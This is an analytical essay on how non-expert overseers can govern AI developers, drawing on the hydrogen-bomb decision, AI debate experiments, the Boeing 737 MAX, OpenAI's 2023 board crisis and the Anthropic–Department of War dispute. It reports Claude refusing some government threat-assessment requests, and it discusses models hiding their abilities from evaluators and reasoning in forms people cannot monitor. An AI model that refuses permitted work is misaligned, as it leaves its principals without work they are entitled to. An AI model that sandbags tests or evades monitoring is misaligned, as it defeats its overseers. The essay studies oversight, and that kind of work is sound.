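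The General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October 1949. Eight of its nine members attended and heard from military, diplomatic and intelligence officials as well as physicists. The eight unanimously opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, as the physicist Herbert York describes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*.

Some of their reasons were technical. Nobody yet knew how to make such a bomb work, although the committee put the chance of success within five years at better than even. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, the work would also have taken resources away from ordinary atomic bombs.

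The committee's other reasons were strategic and moral. Six members, including Oppenheimer, thought that the "extreme dangers to mankind inherent in the proposal wholly outweigh any military advantage" (quoted in Milestone Documents). Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

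These reasons were hard to separate. The moral objection depended partly on the technical claim that the bomb's explosive power had no natural limit, so nobody could confine its effects to military targets. This also made it hard to tell what would change the committee's advice. At his 1954 security clearance hearing, Oppenheimer testified that the opposition could not have been unqualified and permanent but then, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, admitted signing a statement that a super bomb "should never be produced". By then physicists had found a much better design, and he said its technical merits had made it impossible to argue against going ahead. But a purely moral objection should have grown stronger as the bomb became more practical.

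Three of the five commissioners, David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, opposed developing the bomb, while Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean favoured it. They did not divide by expertise, since Smyth, the only physicist, sided with a lawyer and a businessman against a financier and another lawyer. In November the commissioners told Truman in a memorandum that the problem "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within the Commission" (*Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*).

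Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him. They met him on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. In the usual account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, and when his advisers said they could, he replied that the United States had no choice. That day he announced that he had directed the commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he approved a more urgent programme that included preparations for production.

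Truman, a layman, could not judge whether the hydrogen bomb would work, but he didn't need to. His scientists had said that success was more likely than not, and he feared a Soviet monopoly so much that he would probably have accepted much worse odds. He also needed experts to tell him how many atomic bombs the country would have to forgo for the project, but he could weigh that loss once he knew it. The physicists had no special knowledge of how Moscow would respond to American restraint, and Truman's diplomats could guess at least as well. He needed only a rough idea of how many people the bomb could kill to decide whether building it was right.

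Truman may still have judged badly. He never offered to renounce the bomb, and historians disagree about whether such an offer might have succeeded. But if that was a mistake, it was a political one, and a president with a physics degree could have made it too.

The main moral question about the hydrogen bomb was whether to have a weapon that did what its makers intended. An AI overseer's position is harder in one important respect, because much of the danger of a frontier model is that it might not do what its makers intend, and experts disagree about that risk.

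### Which AI decisions separate

| Decision | What the overseer has to value | What experts have to know | Do these separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to build a model for | Which benefits matter most | Whether it is feasible | Well |
| Who gets access first | Fairness, foreign policy | Whether the developer can enforce the limits | Fairly well |
| How much risk to accept | The benefit that would justify a given risk | How large the risk is | Well, unless credible estimates fall on both sides of the limit |
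| Whether to forbid work on offensive cyber tools | Whether anyone should have them | Which skills are useful only for attack | Badly |
| When to stop testing | How bad it would be to miss a danger | What further tests might find | Badly |
| Whether a model may reason in a form that people cannot read | How much efficiency to give up for easier monitoring | How much harder monitoring would become | Badly |
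| How to divide chips among experiments | Usually very little | Nearly everything | Well, so the developer can decide |

Engineers would have to decide what a ban on offensive cyber tools covered, because a model that can find weaknesses in software can help people repair them or exploit them. This is easy to miss, since the ban sounds like an instruction an overseer could give without reading any code. The choice about how a model reasons could determine whether anyone can supervise the model later, but it looks like an engineering detail, and a developer might settle it before the overseer hears of it. An overseer has good reason to ask about this technical decision, as Churchill asked about the speed of convoys.

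Hastings-Woodhouse's board of experts faces the same difficulty, and she admits that there is "not a bright line" between safety and strategy. Board members who worry about falling behind a rival country might accept more risk without meaning to. She also considers a model that the government uses to forecast world events. The board could check how often the model makes misleading predictions, but whether it is wise to use the model also depends on whether a forecast might bring about the event it predicts, and on how adversaries would react. She accepts that a perfect division may be neither feasible nor desirable.

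Experts will therefore make some choices about values, and overseers will make some technical ones. The 1983 committee wanted agencies to put risk assessments in writing and state why the assessors had chosen one assumption over another. If AI developers did this in their safety cases, a lay overseer would at least know which assumptions her approval depended on, though she might not know whether they were correct.

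## Whether a non-expert overseer can tell when the experts are wrong

An overseer can know exactly which assumptions a safety case depends on and still have no idea whether they are correct. She will then often have to accept the developer's judgment. Aghion and Tirole's mathematical model of this situation helps in working out how much her ignorance harms her and when learning more could make things worse.

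### How often the developer decides

In the model, a principal and an agent, here an overseer and a developer, can carry out one of several projects, which look identical until someone investigates them. At least one would turn out very badly, so neither wants to choose at random. With probability *E*, the overseer learns what every project is worth and picks her favourite. Otherwise she relies on the developer, which is informed with probability *e* and, if informed, proposes its own favourite. She approves the proposal because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

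Suppose the overseer is informed with probability *E* = 0.1 and the developer with probability *e* = 0.9. The overseer has formal authority over every decision, but she has real authority only in the 10 per cent of cases where she can make an informed choice. The developer in effect decides in 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), and nothing happens in the other 9 per cent because neither is informed.

Now suppose her favourite project is worth 1 unit to her and the developer's favourite is worth 0.6 on average. Her expected gain is:

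*E* × 1 + (1 − *E*) × *e* × 0.6 = 0.1 + 0.486 = 0.586

She could try to do better by investigating more, which would raise *E* to 0.4.

| | *E* | *e* | Cases the developer decides | Overseer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little scrutiny | 0.1 | 0.9 | 81% | 0.586 |
| More scrutiny, same effort by the developer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 54% | 0.724 |
| More scrutiny, less effort by the developer | 0.4 | 0.5 | 30% | 0.58 |

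Closer scrutiny helps her a good deal if the developer works as hard as before. But a developer that expects her to overrule it more often has less reason to investigate. She still gains unless *e* falls a long way, to below about 0.52. At 0.5, she is slightly worse off than when she knew almost nothing. These figures leave out the time and money she spends informing herself, which also count against closer scrutiny.

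The numbers are invented, so a real overseer cannot use them to decide how much to check. An *e* of 0.9 may also overstate what developers know, given that OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its own agents had done in 2026. The model still shows that an ignorant overseer can do reasonably well if the developer wants roughly what she wants, and that scrutiny can have a hidden drawback.

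That drawback arises mainly when the developer has to search for good ideas. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases in which both sides know beforehand what counts as bad behaviour, such as cheating on taxes or stealing from an employer, and more checking makes people behave better. An overseer who second-guesses every choice of experiment might discourage good research, but she has no similar reason to hold back from checking whether the developer is hiding bad test results.

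The model also assumes that the developer's favourite project is usually good for the overseer. If a few of the developer's proposals would be disastrous, the average value of all its proposals to her could be negative. She should then refuse everything she does not understand, and her expected gain is *E*, which is 0.1 with little scrutiny and 0.4 with more. The developer's effort no longer affects her gain, so the argument against closer scrutiny mostly disappears.

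Aghion and Tirole point out that when one of the possible projects is harmful, an uninformed principal can still use her authority by withholding approval until the agent shows that its proposal is not the harmful one. A safety case is supposed to provide this kind of evidence for AI. But in their model, the principal can check the agent's evidence instantly, without effort or expense, which is rarely possible with evidence about a frontier AI system.

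A developer may also prefer to keep the overseer ignorant, because useful background information would make her more likely to form her own view and overrule the developer. In the model, a subordinate gains from helping its superior only if her favourite project would give it more than a fraction *e* of the benefit it would get from its own. A developer with an *e* of 0.9 would therefore help the overseer only if her choice gave it more than 90 per cent of what it could get by deciding for itself.

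Finally, an informed overseer in the model is never mistaken, but a real one may listen to the wrong expert and feel just as sure.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can justifiably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' track records, their interests and biases, what qualified people think of them, how many other experts agree with each, and the arguments they give.

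Goldman thinks track records may be a non-expert's best evidence about which experts to trust. Only an astronomer can predict today a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anybody there that day can see whether it happens. Someone who has watched many such predictions come true has good reason to trust astronomers, even without understanding their methods.

AI experts have short records on the questions that matter most. Suppose a developer has correctly predicted that each of its ten models would not cause a catastrophe. If the real chance was one in 1,000 each time, a developer that made the same predictions without checking anything would also have had about a 99 per cent chance of being right all ten times. An overseer could get a more useful record by asking rival teams to predict smaller things that she could count herself, such as how many serious ways around a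 model's safeguards outsiders will find within three months of release. But a team that predicts these well may be no better than others at judging whether a model could escape human control.

Experts' interests are usually easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the papers funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may exist because companies chose to fund research on more promising drugs, but a gap this large should make a reader cautious.

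An overseer can easily learn that a developer's engineers own shares in the company, but may struggle to find experts without a stake to compare them with. Many independent evaluators also have ties to developers, and critics may have reputations that depend on AI being dangerous. Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for an outsider to detect, since everyone she might ask for a second opinion has it too.

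Credentials work well when a profession agrees on what its members should know. A patient can infer from a medical degree that established doctors were satisfied with the holder's training. Nobody awards a comparable qualification in judging catastrophic risks from AI, and expertise in machine learning is not a reliable substitute. An overseer who wanted to rely on credentials would first have to decide which group of experts should award them.

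A non-expert overseer might count how many experts are on each side. Goldman argues that this can be misleading, because an expert who merely repeats someone else's opinion adds no evidence. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that a model is safe, and a testing team approves 90 per cent of safe models and 30 per cent of dangerous ones. If the team approves this model, she should raise her estimate to 75 per cent. If a second, equally good team approves it after an independent test, she should raise it to 90 per cent. But if the second team just copies the first, she should stay at 75 per cent. She should also stay there if the second team sometimes disagrees with the first but is as likely to agree when the first team is wrong as when it is right.

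AI evaluators can make the same mistake without copying each other. If two teams use the same published test and the model can recognise it, the model may hide its abilities from both. The overseer would then learn little more from their agreement than from either result alone, so she should ask whether the second team used a different method before counting opinions.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument. One reason to agree with Coady is that a follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow, and that choice is some evidence. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and recommends giving up on the novice/expert problem. A member of the public can often do that by suspending judgment, but an overseer who has been asked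 to approve a model has to make a decision.

The last kind of evidence is the experts' arguments. Novices usually cannot check the technical claims, but Goldman thinks they can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Quick and fluent answers are much weaker evidence, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing the subject well. Leaders who question their experts closely, as in Cohen's "unequal dialogue", rely heavily on this kind of evidence. Researchers have now tested how well ordinary people use it.

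### Experiments with rival AI advisers

The experiments come from research on "scalable oversight", which studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. Debate is usually compared with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the person can question it.

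*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods with questions about science-fiction stories. The AI systems could read the story but the human judges could not. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The debates lasted three rounds. Debaters could quote the story, and a software tool marked the quotations that matched its text. The researchers recruited 30 judges, trained them and kept the best 21.

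Judges were right 60 per cent of the time when they saw only the question and the answers, 78 per cent with a single adviser, and 88 per cent with a debate. In earlier research, people who could read the stories scored about 89 per cent on similar questions, so a debate nearly made up for not having read them. Letting the judges ask questions during the debate did not improve their accuracy. Their confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75 per cent confident in about two-thirds of their answers, and 94 per cent of those were right.

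Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive and tested them on AI judges. In debates, greater persuasiveness made the judges more accurate, because the systems improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. With a single adviser, it made the judges less accurate. A better presentation may therefore leave an overseer worse informed if she hears only from the developer.

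But the stories were a favourable test. The judges lacked only information, and they could be sure that the marked quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check a dishonest debater could invent a different story. They also used models that developers had trained to be honest, and they do not know how debate would work with deceptive ones.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject about which people already had strong opinions. In the study, 68 people, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims about the disease. The AI systems had relevant sources to cite. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, whereas a single AI adviser lowered it slightly.

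When a single correct adviser disagreed with judges who were initially wrong, about 75 per cent of them changed to the right answer. But only about 49 per cent of judges who were initially right kept their answer when a mistaken adviser disagreed, so a single adviser could do nearly as much harm as good. Judges were also overconfident after both methods, especially when they were more than 80 per cent sure, so an overseer should be careful about relying on her own certainty.

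The largest of these studies had the least encouraging results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. For each subject, they deliberately included about as many people with a false general belief as with a true one. The debaters had no tool for verifying quotations.

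| Study | Subject | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Stories the judges had not read | 60% (separate test) to 78% | 60% (separate test) to 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Covid-19 claims | 61.4% to 60.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science and technology | 51.3% to 48.8% | 41.3% to 57.6% |

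Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. Debate beat a single adviser in each subject, but 57.6 per cent accuracy is not far above that. An overseer who was wrong about two models in every five could not safely rely on her own verdicts. The judges did improve on their earlier beliefs, which is evidence that debate corrects mistakes, but it doesn't show that debate makes people reliable.

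Carro and colleagues also tested ways of combining several people's judgments. After a debate, they counted the judges' votes, giving more weight to more confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before they talked to each other and 62.2 per cent afterwards. A board of lay overseers might therefore do well to have its members write down their votes before any discussion.

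Other experiments suggest that people are not naturally good at resisting false arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked to AI systems that defended true or false claims. When people had little confidence in their own view, false claims persuaded them as much as true ones. They resisted falsehoods better when they were already confident of the truth, but 45 per cent of the answers they initially gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. An overseer who knows the limits of her knowledge may therefore be easy to mislead if she hears only one side.

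Debate might also become less effective as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four did worse as the supervised system became stronger. Developers may soon use such systems to write their safety cases.

### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

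The experiments last a few minutes and nobody gets hurt if the judge is wrong. A regulator misjudged a real safety question with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate some of its design checks to a manufacturer's employees. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who had some role in this system. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate has more real authority when the superior is overloaded in this way.

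During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the plane's horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted activation within four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

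The FAA was an expert overseer, with many engineers and pilots who could have understood the danger of MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, if they had known the facts. An international review panel concluded in 2019 that the FAA's limited awareness of MCAS had left it unable to assess the software independently. Expertise therefore does not make up for missing information, and an overseer without expertise would have had even less chance of noticing what was missing.

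In December 2015, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble with MCAS. An official who talked regularly to such employees might have heard about the problem three years before the first crash. But in a 2016 survey of these employees, 39 per cent of those who replied perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

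In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA's own analysts also warned that without a repair the planes could have an estimated 15 or so more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Officials did not need to be engineers to see that this was a very large number. Senior officials let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, apparently trusting that pilots could manage now that they knew about the danger. The second crash happened three months later.

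One failure doesn't show how often delegation fails. The FAA relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became extremely safe, and nobody publishes a comparable report when the system works. The FAA might also have missed the problem if it had done all the work itself, since its engineers would still have depended on Boeing's data. An AI overseer would probably have a harder job, because aviation regulators have long experience of how planes crash and detailed standards for preventing it.

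### Expert leaders in hospitals and banks

The evidence on whether organisations do better when experts lead them is mixed. In 2011 Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership, looked at the chief executives of about 100 highly ranked American hospitals in each of three fields: cancer, digestive disorders and heart disease. Hospitals run by doctors had quality scores about 25 per cent higher than those run by professional managers.

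Goodall compared hospitals at one moment in time, which cannot establish that the doctors who ran them made them better. Excellent hospitals may find it easier to attract doctors who want to manage. The economists Katharina Janke, Carol Propper and Raffaella Sadun later followed English public hospitals as they changed chief executives, and found little sign that the choice of executive affected performance. If that is generally true, the executive's training cannot matter much. Both studies also concern chief executives, who run hospitals, whereas an overseer supervises the people who run them.

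Bank directors are a closer comparison. Harald Hau and Marcel Thum studied nearly 600 members of the supervisory boards of Germany's 29 largest banks. Banks whose boards had less education and experience in finance lost more money in the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Ownership complicates this evidence against lay overseers, because the less qualified boards mostly belonged to publicly owned banks, whose directors included many politicians. These banks may have lost money partly because of how their owners wanted to use them.

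A study by Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took greater risks before the 2008 financial crisis and did worse during it. The researchers suggest that these directors supported risks that seemed good for shareholders at the time. Shareholders keep the profits when a gamble succeeds, while creditors and taxpayers may pay for part of the losses if it fails.

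The two bank studies are compatible if expertise mainly makes directors better at getting what they want. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, expertise raises *E* without bringing the overseer's aims closer to the public's. An expert director of an AI company might understand a dangerous model very well and approve it because she thinks the profits justify the risk.

### Help for a lay overseer

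Using rival advisers has the best experimental support, but in the experiments one of the two was always right. Two teams reporting on a frontier model might both be wrong, perhaps because neither thought of the relevant danger. An overseer should therefore ask each team what both might have missed. She should also keep her own copy of the test records so she can check that the passages each side quotes are genuine. This gives her something like the verified quotations that judges had in Khan and colleagues' experiments. A team could still quote selectively, but the other team would have a strong reason to point out the omissions.

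The Boeing case supports the Gladstone report's recommendation that overseers talk directly to researchers, because the people doing the work can notice a problem long before their managers mention it. But an overseer who hears many private worries may not know which ones matter, and an employee with a grudge can be convincing. The overseer could ask her own analysts to investigate each serious worry, then count how many remain unanswered when the developer asks for approval.

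In-house analysts can turn technical information into something a lay overseer can use, as the FAA's did when they estimated the number of future crashes. They are much less useful if their superiors side with the company whenever it disagrees with them. According to the House committee's report, FAA managers accepted Boeing's position on protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables from engine debris, despite objections from several of the agency's specialists. In-house analysts can also be wrong, and an overseer who hears only from them is much like someone with a single adviser, so she still needs critics who do not work for her.

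AI assistants are the cheapest aid and probably the least dependable. When Carro and colleagues had a person join a discussion with two AI systems after a debate, accuracy rose only from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could easily be chance. When AI models judged the debates themselves, results varied widely. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller Google model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. An overseer would not know beforehand whether debate would make her assistant more or less accurate.

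AI assistants that are usually right create another difficulty, because people have to notice their rare mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who worked with such a system, and finds that giving them useful help was not easy. An overseer can use AI more safely for tasks whose results she can check, such as finding the page of a long safety case that supports a particular claim. If she asks AI whether the claim is true, she should ask systems from different developers, not only the one whose model she is reviewing.

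## Whether developers will follow an overseer that depends on them

An overseer with excellent advisers may know exactly what she wants from a developer and still be unable to get it. If she needs its work more than it needs her approval, the developer can refuse an order or threaten to leave, and she may have to give way. Learning more about the technology would not help her much, because she lacks the power to make the developer comply.

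### The governor's dilemma

Governments do much of their work through other organisations. Economists usually think the main difficulty is that the organisation doing the work (the agent) knows more than the government it works for (the principal). Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2019), in *Competence versus control*, argue that power is a more fundamental problem. An agent with rare skills has power over the principal because it can provide benefits and cause trouble. The principal, whom they call the governor, can reduce that power by controlling the agent tightly, but then benefits less from its skills. This "governor's dilemma" is the source of the competence-control trade-off.

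An overseer's control could make AI developers less competent. A government that insisted on approving every experiment would slow the research it wanted, and one that let only its own citizens work on a model would lose many good researchers. An evaluator who took instructions from a minister might remain just as skilled, but the public would have less reason to believe her reports.

A developer's leverage depends on how easily the overseer can replace it, so even an excellent developer has little leverage if an equally good rival exists and switching is easy. Suppose a ministry values the best model at 100 and a rival's at 90. If the first developer insists on conditions that reduce its model's value to the ministry to 80, the ministry will switch. The ministry would accept those conditions if the rival's model were worth only 40, or if it were worth 90 but changing suppliers cost 15, leaving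 the ministry with 75.

Abbott and colleagues distinguish four modes of governing through an agent, based on how the governor controls the agent before and after it takes on its role. Beforehand, the governor either grants the agent new authority or enlists one that already has its own. Afterwards, the governor either can give orders or has to rely on persuasion and support.

| Mode | Source of the agent's authority | Control afterwards | An AI example | Where the fit is loose |
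|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The governor grants it | Orders and dismissal | OpenAI's board and its chief executive in 2023 | The chief executive had support of his own among staff and investors |
| Trusteeship | The governor grants it | Little, because the trustee decides independently | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees choose directors but do not run the company, and shareholders can change the arrangement |
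| Cooptation | The agent already has it | Orders, usually in return for some benefit | The Department of War's use of Anthropic's models | Anthropic never agreed to accept orders about every use |
| Orchestration | The agent already has it | Persuasion and support | The voluntary testing framework of June 2026 | The government also has compulsory powers, such as export controls |

A governor sometimes wants the lack of control that comes with trusteeship. A company that could overrule its trustees whenever it liked, for example, would find it hard to convince anyone that they protected the public. Orchestration suits a government that needs a company's cooperation but has no legal power to demand it.

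### Private experts and autonomous weapons

Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, used this theory to explain how the American government has dealt with private experts on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In their account, officials are inclined to leave private experts alone when technology changes quickly, because that makes the experts more valuable, but want more control when competition with other powers is strong.

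Johansen and Kruck judged the strength of each pressure from figures such as patents and military spending and from what officials said at the time. They then compared these judgments with the government's approach in four periods.

| Period | Technological change | Competition with other powers | Government's main approach | Why officials were dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Developing technology jointly with companies and universities | Mixed results, including an autonomous weapon that the military abandoned |
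| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Letting companies largely regulate themselves | The Army struggled to oversee Boeing on a large project and eventually cancelled it |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | Building expertise inside the military | Companies were better at attracting talent |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Buying more from companies under strict rules | Too early to say |

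The United States spent about seven times as much as China on defence in 2010 but only 3.7 times as much in 2015, and US officials responded by trying to build up the military's own expertise. After the number of AI patents worldwide rose by 62.7 per cent from 2021 to 2022, officials again relied more heavily on companies, this time with binding rules and closer monitoring. Party politics explains these changes less well, because the in-house approach was strongest under Trump's first administration, and Republicans usually prefer to leave such work to business.

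The study covers only four periods, and each combination of pressures appears once, so it cannot rule out other explanations. Its classification of the late 2010s is also doubtful. Johansen and Kruck describe the growth of computing power in those years as steady, but in 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. If technological change was strong, their theory should have predicted strict rules for companies several years earlier.

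Both pressures were strong in 2026, so the theory predicts strict regulation of AI developers that year. The Trump administration only partly fit that prediction, because it put export controls on Anthropic's models but made its testing framework voluntary.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A governor that delegates should have good control over its agent, because it can take back the job it gave. OpenAI's board had this kind of control over the chief executive in 2023. It was the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI's commercial business, and its directors had a duty to ensure that AGI benefited all of humanity. They could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, without asking employees or investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board.

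Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy expert; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave the public no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the announcement.

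Investors and senior staff immediately pressed the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Hours later, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever, who had changed his mind about removing Altman, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, since they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

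Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, joined him. Altman did not immediately get his board seat back, and he agreed to an internal investigation.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The summary also said that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about safety or the pace of development. Altman then rejoined the board. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check these conclusions.

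Other accounts are harsher. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the directors and misinformed them about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. If these accounts are right, the board also lacked reliable information about the company. But by November 2023 the directors had learned enough to decide to remove Altman, and they still could not keep him out.

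The dismissal failed mainly because nearly all the staff were prepared to leave, and Microsoft had offered them somewhere to continue their work. The directors probably made this worse by not securing Microsoft's support beforehand and not explaining their reasons to the staff. Toner has said they feared Altman would stop them if he heard of the plan. If the board had shown its evidence to senior managers beforehand, it might have kept some of them, but it would still have needed Microsoft's computers.

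### The Department of War and Anthropic

A government has powers that a company's board lacks, but the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) also had trouble getting a developer to do what it wanted. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year military agreement worth up to $200 million.

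Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see the military's requests to Claude or shut the model down once the military had it.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Officials replied that elected leaders and their appointees make military decisions, and that a supplier should have no veto over those decisions.

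The department also has a practical argument. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, so commanders might not be able to count on it in an emergency. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a similar point about any essential supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. But a model that refuses requests because of its training is a different problem from a contract that forbids two uses, and removing the contract terms would not have stopped the refusals.

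On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Dario Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. According to the district court, Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it.

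Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he signed designations under two laws naming Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 4 March Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, was still negotiating with Amodei and told him they were "very close".

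Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Section 4713, from a 2018 law on procurement security |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Disruption or manipulation of a product by any person |
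| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. In August she found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them. National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* notes that the government conceded it had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. But Lin left officials free to choose another supplier.

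Her ruling also shows how an overseer's ignorance can affect the way it uses its power. Michael's memo justifying the designation warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The district court found that the company had no technical means to do this. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect, and relied instead on its distrust of Anthropic. An overseer that had understood this earlier might have chosen a milder response, such as letting the contract end.

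Anthropic's lawyer made much the same suggestion to the appeals court in May, arguing that a government that did not trust Claude could simply stop buying it (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The government's lawyer replied that the department had needed to act quickly and that Anthropic might invent new limits later.

The appeals court accepted the government's case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems posed a national security risk. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the two judges held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Openly stated contract terms could therefore count as manipulating a product.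 Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority stretched the word "manipulate" too far. Anthropic warned that the majority's reading could apply to almost every government contractor. That worry seems reasonable, since many suppliers attach conditions to their products.

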